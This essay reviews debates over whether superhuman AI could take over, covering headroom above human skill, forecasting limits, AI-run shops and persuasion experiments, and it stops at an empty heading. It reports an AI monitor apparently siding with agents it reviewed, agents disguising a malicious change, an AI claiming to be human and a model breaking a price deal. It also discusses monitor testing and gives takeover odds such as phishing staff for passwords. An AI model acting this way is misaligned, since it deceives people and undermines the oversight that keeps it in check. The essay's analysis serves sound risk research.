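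Grace also concedes that AI may be so useful that people use it even though they distrust it. The wide use of agents by 2026 suggests that this is already happening in software. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI came to write most code changes while human review declined. Distrust did lead OpenAI to shut down the research model and the models derived from it after the July incident. But OpenAI acted only after visible harm, and an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give people no such reason to stop using it.

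METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to avoid relying on an AI one distrusts. The records were too long for people to read in the six days available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen access to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no specific instance of Sol lying but could not rule it out. Sol may have judged poorly rather than sided with the other agents, but either fault would make it less reliable for monitoring other AIs.

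People can test such a guard by planting fake violations among the real ones. Researchers at Redwood Research studied this method in *AI Control* (2023), using one copy of GPT-4 to check code that another had written. If half of all violations are fakes and the guard can't tell which, a guard that lets ten violations through has about a one in a thousand chance of letting through only real ones. The test stops working once the guard can recognize the fakes, so people have to keep making fakes good enough to fool a system that may be more capable than they are.

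## How much room there is above human ability

An AI can be vastly better than people at a task only if the best possible performance is far above the best human performance. Grace notes that this headroom varies from task to task, and calls it an open question how much there is in the areas that would matter for AI risk. The amount also depends on whether the AI is compared with people working unaided or with people who have good tools.

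### Tasks with little room

No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because two players who know the game always draw. Grace puts reliably solving a Rubik's cube and getting energy out of fuel in the same group of tasks, where people know what the best result looks like and can come close to it.

For other tasks, people haven't reached the best possible result but already get most of the value. Grace supposes that forks are 95% as good as they can be. A perfect fork would then be worth only about 5% more than an ordinary one, no matter how quickly a machine could design it.

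Headroom can also be small because a task soon becomes too hard for anyone. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow into large errors in the forecast. If the errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as accurate, which more thought cannot supply. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional ten-day forecast on about 90% of the measures tested, but it did not extend useful forecasts by weeks.

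Some tasks run into limits on computing instead. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that one form of persuasion is "NP-complete", which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method quickly finds one in every case. In simplified form, the persuader has to convince an audience by choosing which known facts to use in framing an event. With 30 facts there are about a billion selections, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. An AI that tried every selection and worked a thousand times as fast as its rival could handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

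This result concerns the hardest cases. A persuader rarely needs the best possible selection, and good shortcuts often exist for problems of this type. The proof also gives no reason to think people are already close to the limit.

### Tasks with a lot of room

Grace expects a lot of room above human ability in tasks where finishing twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time. In pure mathematics, a machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person might finish a project almost a hundred times as fast. A medical project might take two years of thinking and ten years of trials. Eliminating the thinking would make it only 1.2 times as fast. Grace imagines a short golden age of science, after which progress remains extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck.

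Grace also expects room above human ability where people use poor methods. Before calculators, people could have guessed that machines would be far better at arithmetic, because a person can keep only a few digits in mind and nothing about arithmetic requires that limit. People also often reuse mental abilities suited to other purposes. For example, Grace seems to rely on her intuitions about water when she thinks about the economy.

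In some fields there are independent reasons to think the best possible result far exceeds anything people have achieved. Some of Grace's critics point to living cells, which contain molecular machinery that engineers cannot yet match. Evolution produced it without any intelligence, so a capable designer might go much further. Cells are good evidence that better technology is possible, but not that an AI could find it by thinking alone, since evolution took billions of years of trial and error.

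### Beating an opponent and gaining more

Contests are a special case in Grace's classification. An improvement that would hardly matter in a fork can decide a contest, because the result depends on being better than the opponent. Further improvement stays valuable to each side as long as both keep improving, but the prize does not grow. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both get brilliant AI, the courts may convict about as many people as before.

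Grace distinguishes between beating humans and getting more out of an activity than humans ever have. In a contest with a fixed prize, AI can probably beat people, but it cannot get more than people ever got. Advertising might work the same way, since much better advertisements could soon lead to much better resistance.

Whether AI could take over depends on its ability to beat people. If AI won control of the world, it might gain only what people already had, but people would have lost it. In Grace's courtroom example, the balance also depends on both sides having similar AI. A prosecutor with the only brilliant system would win far more cases.

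### Chess ratings and perfect play

Grace wonders whether someone could work out how high chess ratings would have to go before play became perfect, and says she does not know the answer. Chess players use the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The stronger player's expected score per game is

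*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the stronger player's lead in rating points.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest chess rating any person has achieved. Enthusiasts who test chess programs rate the strongest, Stockfish, at about 3650. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish would lead by 768 points, and Carlsen at his best could expect to score about one point in 100 games. A good club player might be rated 1800, so Stockfish's lead over Carlsen would be roughly 70% of Carlsen's lead over the club player. Strong programs can also beat many good players after starting a piece down.

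Nobody doubts that the gap is very large, but the comparison is rough because programs get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs. Top players and programs have rarely played serious matches on equal terms since 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz.

Perfect chess play is harder to rate. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan studied how the size of players' mistakes falls as their ratings rise. He extended the trend to players who make no mistakes and estimated that perfect play would rate about 3600. Stockfish's rating is already slightly higher, so the two figures can't both be correct and on the same scale.

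Frequent draws make the top of the chess rating scale especially hard to interpret. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, although nobody has proved it. Suppose a perfect player wins 2% of its games against a very strong program and draws the rest. Its average score is 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 rating points. If it won 10% and drew the rest, its lead would be 35 points. The gap shrinks towards zero as the weaker side learns to avoid losing, even if the perfect player understands the game far more deeply. Testers often start games between programs from unbalanced positions, because otherwise too few games would have a winner.

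People who have chess programs are also close to this ceiling. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. So there is huge room above an unaided person's ability in chess, but little above that of a person who follows a good program's advice. A defender who only has to avoid losing can hold out against a player who sees much further ahead.

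### Poker and Diplomacy

Chess players can see the whole board, but military commanders and negotiators, like poker players, have to act without knowing what the other side has or intends. The simplest game of this kind is rock, paper, scissors. Someone who chooses each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent, but won't gain an advantage over a bad player either.

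Poker programs look for a strategy with similar protection. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a common method in which the program goes through the possible situations repeatedly and calculates the "regret" for each action, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that action. An early program, Polaris, switched between several ready-made strategies according to how each was performing. It narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six.

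Researchers know almost exactly how well it is possible to play one simple version of poker, two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta published a strategy that even a perfect opponent could beat by only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. (The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets.) If the aim is to avoid losing, almost no improvement on that strategy is possible, although a player could win more by exploiting a weak opponent's habits.

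Superior skill takes much longer to show in poker than in chess because luck plays a larger part. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker without fixed bet sizes, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. If results over 100 hands typically vary by about 150 big blinds in either direction, such a program would be ahead only about 54% of the time after 100 hands and about 84% of the time after 10,000. An AI that tried to seize control might have only one attempt, so even a clear advantage in skill might not make it confident of winning. It could reduce the role of luck by waiting for a better opportunity or by taking many small steps.

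The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation, because none of the seven players trying to conquer Europe can get far without allies, who may break their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games online against people and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It averaged about 26% of the available points, compared with 14% for an equal split.

Cicero's result is impressive but far short of Stockfish's dominance. When several players compete, the others can unite against the leader, so better calculation gives a smaller advantage. Cicero is also much older than today's language models, so its result does not show how well a current system could play.

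### Whether headroom in a few tasks is enough

Some of Grace's critics accept that many tasks have little headroom but deny that this weakens the case for AI risk. They say the argument requires a lot of headroom in only two places. AI must be able to do some valuable tasks much better than people, so that companies have reason to build very capable systems. There must also be headroom in taking over the world, which they define as AI being better at taking over than people are at defending themselves.

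They are right that forks don't matter, and the mathematical results of 2026 leave little doubt that at least some valuable tasks have a lot of headroom. But their claim about takeover is close to the conclusion they need, and they offer no detailed support for it. They say they expect most of their readers to agree.

Taking over the world also requires many tasks, and the one with the least room for improvement over human ability could limit the overall chance of success. Suppose a plan has five steps that must all succeed, and people would have a 50% chance at each of the first four and a 10% chance at the fifth, or about 0.6% overall. If an AI raises the first four chances to 99% but cannot improve the fifth, its overall chance is still below 10%. But the AI would look for a plan without the difficult step, and defenders would have to make sure that every plan included such a step.

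### The claim that people are near the limit in forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI will greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan separates three limits on human ability. Chess players are limited by computing power, and a faster machine can overcome that limit. Writing is limited by the nature of the task itself, and medical research by a lack of knowledge. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess." The limits on writing and medical research resemble Grace's reasons for expecting little headroom.

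In the essay, they apply this to two abilities that could matter a great deal in a takeover. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in both areas is irreducible because chance plays a large part.

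A common way to score forecasts illustrates what they mean. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Skill can reduce only part of a forecaster's expected error, because the rest comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Nearly all of that error would remain even if an AI forecast perfectly.

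But the true probability in this formula depends on what information is available. A candidate may seem to have a 70% chance of winning to someone who has read the polls, and a 95% chance to someone who can combine the polls with millions of other clues. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore true only if trained people already extract nearly everything useful from the information they can get.

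In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Later they would have said the same of individual "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and then of teams of them. The project adds that evolution did not select people for forecasting scores. It admits that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

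Past improvement shows that earlier supposed limits were not real, but not how far away the real limit is. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, gives a stronger example. Predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the stall was due to the methods rather than the problem itself. But proteins follow stable physical laws, and AlphaFold could learn from many known structures. Elections offer far fewer examples, and the conditions change between them.

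To refute the forecasting prediction, AI would have to beat trained teams by a clear margin on the same questions, with the same time and information, while the teams used their usual tools. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a "meaningful" margin is, so the testers would have to choose one in advance. If they chose 0.01 on the Brier score, and the difference between the two sides' scores typically varied by 0.1 from question to question, they would need about 400 independent questions to distinguish skill from luck.

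The 2026 critique says that events are already falsifying both predictions, but its evidence on forecasting was that AI had passed the median member of the public and was catching up with superforecasters. The prediction about forecasting allows for both, and also for parity with superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* expects it to become clear within a year or two whether AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the best people or continue far beyond them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved on the consensus of prediction markets by combining it with an AI's forecasts, which is one sign that there is still room to improve.

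Persuasion is harder to test. The prediction concerns trained persuaders and requests that harm the person who agrees to them, so an AI that beat ordinary people in a debate would not be enough to confirm it. A fair experiment would have to measure whether people give up something of real value, such as money or access to a secure system, but researchers cannot ethically let the harm be serious.

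In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, and that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That would give institutions time to act even if AI became far better than people at forecasting. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released.

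## Whether greater intelligence improves long-range planning

An AI that wanted to control the world might need plans that run for years. Barak and Edelman argue that skill in processing information helps less the further ahead one plans, because outcomes depend more on things nobody can know yet. At long enough horizons, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as assuming that the economy will grow at its long-run average rate.

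Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. Forecasting centres' enormous computer models predict tomorrow's rain far better than any simple rule. For a single day six months away, they do hardly better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting follows a similar pattern. Companies and countries are especially hard to predict because their future depends on many people, who are themselves hard to predict.

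Barak and Edelman also cite advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. He tells forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb comes close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistics do no better than chance. Effort helps most on questions of middling difficulty. Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to lie in this middle range too, in tasks with a fairly short horizon, rather than in long-term work such as running a company.

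### How errors grow in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by *ε*, the error doubles every *τ* days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *Δ*. The forecast is then useful for

*T* = *τ* × log₂(*Δ*/*ε*) days.

The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial accuracy. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the horizon by about 20 days (2 × log₂(1,000)). Another 20 days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the originals.

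The time errors take to double matters just as much. The planets also move chaotically, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets take about ten million years to grow tenfold. A chaotic system can therefore be predictable for longer than anyone would plan ahead.

Barak and Edelman claim that small initial differences matter a great deal later for companies and countries, but not that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Nobody has measured the doubling time of forecasting errors in politics or business, and it probably varies from question to question. If errors about some political question doubled every two years, a thousandfold improvement in accuracy would extend the forecasting horizon by about 20 years. The logarithmic relationship alone therefore does not rule out an AI planning years ahead.

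### What weather forecasts have achieved

Meteorologists have measured how far ahead they can forecast the weather. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that useful forecasts had lengthened by about one day per decade. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the practical limit for day-to-day weather was about ten days, and that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five more. A five-day gain corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half.

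Even perfect instruments might not help much beyond that. Edward Lorenz, who discovered chaos in weather models, argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the last, and they would never reach far beyond two weeks. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that forecasts become random at about 15 days.

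AI has so far improved forecasts mostly within this limit. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented GenCast, which estimates the probabilities of different weather conditions up to 15 days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures and produced each forecast in eight minutes on one chip.

One experiment suggests the limit may be further away. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its output matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the model stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they used the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so this was not a forecast. The same conditions helped a second AI model much less, so the adjustments had partly corrected faults in the first model. Other researchers have found that AI weather models can fail to reproduce the rapid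 growth of tiny errors, which may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

### Technology and resources keep growing

Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos erases information about the past only when a system stays within fixed bounds and settles into a stable pattern. Weather is chaotic but stays within a familiar range, so today's weather has almost no effect on the chance of rain a year from now. Technology and wealth, however, have grown for centuries and are still far from any physical limit, so an early advantage in them can last or even increase. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 4%, the second will be about 60% larger after 50 years, even if nobody can predict the recessions in between.

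Barak replied that one can separate history into a predictable part and a chaotic part that is only noise in the long run. He expected a fairly simple rule to capture the predictable part, because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy answered that many processes happen at once at different speeds and that the fast ones shape the slow ones, so a planner can start from what it wants the slow processes to do and work backwards to the fast ones it can influence now.

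Barak's reply is more convincing about predicting growth than about causing it. For decades, anyone could extend the trend in computer chips to predict further improvement, but designing the better chips took great skill. An AI could likewise gain a lasting advantage through better engineering without being any better at predicting the distant future. Kosoy's objection explains how such an advantage could last, but does not show that superior long-range strategy would produce it.

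Steering towards a goal also takes less foresight than predicting the whole route. Drivers can't predict the traffic half an hour ahead, but they usually arrive because they keep adjusting to it. If errors double every two days and a planner removes them every two days, they never grow more than twofold. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system on a regular path. Frequent correction would favour an AI that reacts faster than people, but people would also be making corrections, and some of those would undo the AI's.

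### Where more intelligence helps most

Barak and Edelman illustrate their claim with a diagram in which the skill needed for the best possible forecast rises with the horizon and then falls, because no method beats a simple rule for the distant future. Another commenter on their essay thought that the required skill usually keeps rising, because even very chaotic systems have some structure that is hard to find, and choosing a good rule of thumb takes skill. On this view, though, a little more intelligence improves forecasts most at intermediate horizons.

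Suppose one forecaster can predict the weather 10 days ahead and another, with measurements a thousand times as accurate, can predict it 30 days ahead. Both can forecast tomorrow's weather well and neither can say much about day 60, so the second forecaster's advantage lies mainly between days 10 and 30. Similarly, an AI could have a large strategic advantage without being able to predict the distant future, provided it could predict somewhat further ahead than its opponents and the outcome depended on events in the period that only it could predict.

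Good forecasters predict world events much better than ordinary ones. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill made the horizon five times as long, at least for the kind of questions used in forecasting tournaments. The study does not show whether a much better forecaster could extend it fivefold again.

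### Plans that need little foresight

An AI that understood these limits could choose a plan that does not depend on a long chain of predictions. A plan that needs ten predictions to come true, each with an independent 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time, while one that needs only three succeeds about 51% of the time. The AI could also prepare a fallback for every step. If each fallback also had an independent 80% chance of working, the ten-step plan would succeed about 66% of the time.

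One critic of Barak and Edelman therefore expected a hostile AI to use a short, simple plan that relied on superior engineering rather than elaborate strategy. A reader of their blog added that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails.

Barak and Edelman can answer that they expect people's own AI tools to be most powerful on short tasks. Both sides would then have strong tools for a short plan, and the result would depend on who used them better and who struck first. If so, the unpredictability of the world protects people only from an AI that needs long-range strategy to win.

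### AI against expert forecasters

The best human forecasters beat AI in early contests. In 2024 and 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Quarter | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
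|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The bots showed no sign of catching up over the year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

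AI came close to superforecasters sooner on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best AI at the time. Its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, equated that with about a year of AI progress, and projected a tie for November 2026.

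AI systems tied with superforecasters about four months earlier than expected. In its July results, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. For the best system, made by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a difference of that size would often appear by chance between equally good forecasters. That system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which tend to concern one-off events. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from databases, such as those about share prices, where looking up past figures helps a great deal.

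The superforecasters did not answer the same questions as these systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that they made their forecasts in mid-2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human baseline also depends heavily on a small set of questions. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 market questions as much weight as 521 database questions.

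People and AI answered the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament that runs for about four months. In the round that ended on 5 September 2026, AI won for the first time, taking first, second and fifth place. One man in Texas had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

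*Telling the Future* attributes AI's success at forecasting mainly to the amount of research it can do. In half an hour, an AI can do work that would take the paper's author a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. This fits Tetlock's advice that extra effort helps on questions of middling difficulty. AI's success does not show that it can predict events that were previously unpredictable.

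### Predicting the effects of an action

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen. A planner has the harder task of knowing what will happen if it acts in a certain way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

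Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist afterwards. A forecaster could rightly expect a worse economy if the opposition wins, even though its victory would not be the cause. To study this, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers, unlike real planners, can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.

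AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous Millennium Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly when a technology is changing fast. An AI planning a takeover during such a period might have the same difficulty, as would the people trying to anticipate it.

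### Businesses run by AI

Some companies have tested planning more directly by letting AI run a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in its San Francisco office, set up with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claude lost money at first, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

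For a second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive and new tools, including one that let the shopkeeper collect payment before ordering goods. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. At least part of the improvement came from ordinary business discipline, which takes little foresight.

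In a more ambitious experiment in April 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna, powered by Claude, $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff and predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. Five months after the opening, the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the $100,000 also had to cover rent, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 loss.

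Luna, an AI store manager, made mostly basic mistakes. It repeatedly asked an employee to remove a loose coaster that was really a built-in electrical cover. The employee said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself.

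None of this is good evidence that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning. Poor memory and misread photographs have little to do with how unpredictable the future is, and a better model could avoid both. It is also hard to tell how much of the loss was Luna's fault without a similar shop run by a human for comparison.

Simulations can cover a longer period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an AI runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version where three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 did best, with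 an average of $11,182, while GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Competition lowers profits, so the $11,182 is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate. A simulated year is more predictable than a real one, since the designers decide in advance what kinds of surprise can occur.

### Horizons that remain untested

Nobody has yet tested AI forecasts or plans over many years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the oldest superforecaster predictions on ForecastBench date from mid-2024. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test.

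Researchers could get an answer sooner by training an AI only on text written before a certain date, then asking it to predict the following decades. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know what had happened.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues assessed predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Knowledge can therefore improve forecasts over decades, at least on some slow-moving questions, so a more capable forecaster could sometimes have an advantage even 25 years ahead.

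## How far AI exceeds people at persuasion and hacking

An AI has no body and no legal right to own property. To gain money, equipment or more computers for its own aims, it would have to persuade people to provide them or break into the systems that control them. Bostrom listed both skills, as "social manipulation" and "hacking", among the superpowers that a superintelligence might have.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking but are sceptical about manipulation. As an example, they write that a large advantage in intelligence helps little when trying to talk a dog out of its bone.

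But a dog keeps its bone partly because it cannot follow an argument, whereas adults sometimes give up valuable things because of a forecast, a legal threat or a moral principle. Being able to follow arguments exposes people to clever false ones, but it also lets them ask for evidence or consult a friend. The dog example is therefore weak evidence of how easily AI could persuade people, which researchers have tested directly.

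### AI against champion debaters

By 2025, AI could match or beat ordinary people at persuasion. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4 in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Hause Lin and colleagues had AI argue for candidates before elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). The AI moved opposing voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by about 10 in Canada and Poland.

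In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published the first large comparison of AI with expert persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets. In the first three, each target rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

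| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

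AI won by supplying more information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

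Each of the AI's messages, then, was only about as persuasive as one from a well-prepared champion debater. This gives Barak and Edelman some support, because the experiment found no sign that the AI made arguments the best human debaters couldn't make. But nobody will slow an AI down outside an experiment, and it can talk to thousands of people at once. Its lead might shrink in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words in a second.

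### From a changed opinion to lasting obedience

The fourth experiment measured donations, because a target can change an opinion without giving anything up. Each target received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

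When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets again in September 2026, most of the effect on opinions had faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the targets of the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeals had a detectable effect on what they gave.

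An AI that relied on human helpers would need them to keep helping for months, perhaps at the risk of losing their jobs or going to prison, while colleagues and the police urged them to stop. In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side, and the most anyone could lose was £1. The donations therefore do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI could also talk to the same person every day, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

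Some requests, such as one for an employee's password, need only a moment of agreement, but the AI still has to avoid people who will report it. Suppose it approaches employees one at a time, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 100 chance of raising the alarm. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. If the AI were three times as persuasive, roughly its advantage over the canvassers, the chance would rise to 23%. It could improve its odds by choosing its targets carefully, or by making the request look routine so that fewer people would report it.

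The experiments therefore show that AI is clearly more persuasive than individual people, including experts, in short written conversations. Each expert worked alone, so the results do not show how AI would compare with a campaign team. They also do not show how well AI would persuade staff whose organization trains them to refuse certain requests.

### Persuasion when the target has AI help

AI's lead in persuasion may not last if better persuasion leads to better resistance, as Grace expects with advertising. She imagines something similar in business strategy, where a few rounds of attack and defence would end in a new balance once everyone recognized the new methods. But resistance takes time to develop, and it does little for the first people targeted by a new method.

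People in the 2026 experiments showed little resistance of their own. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. An AI adviser could help, and part of the technology exists, since Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to pick out claims and check them against the web. But a fact-checker would not stop a persuader who made only true claims and left out other arguments. The adviser would also have to supply those arguments, and a developer could influence what it said by deciding which positions its models will defend.

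The four experiments did not test Grace's expectation, because none gave the targets such an adviser. In earlier research, simply telling people that an AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive.

### Hacking simulated networks

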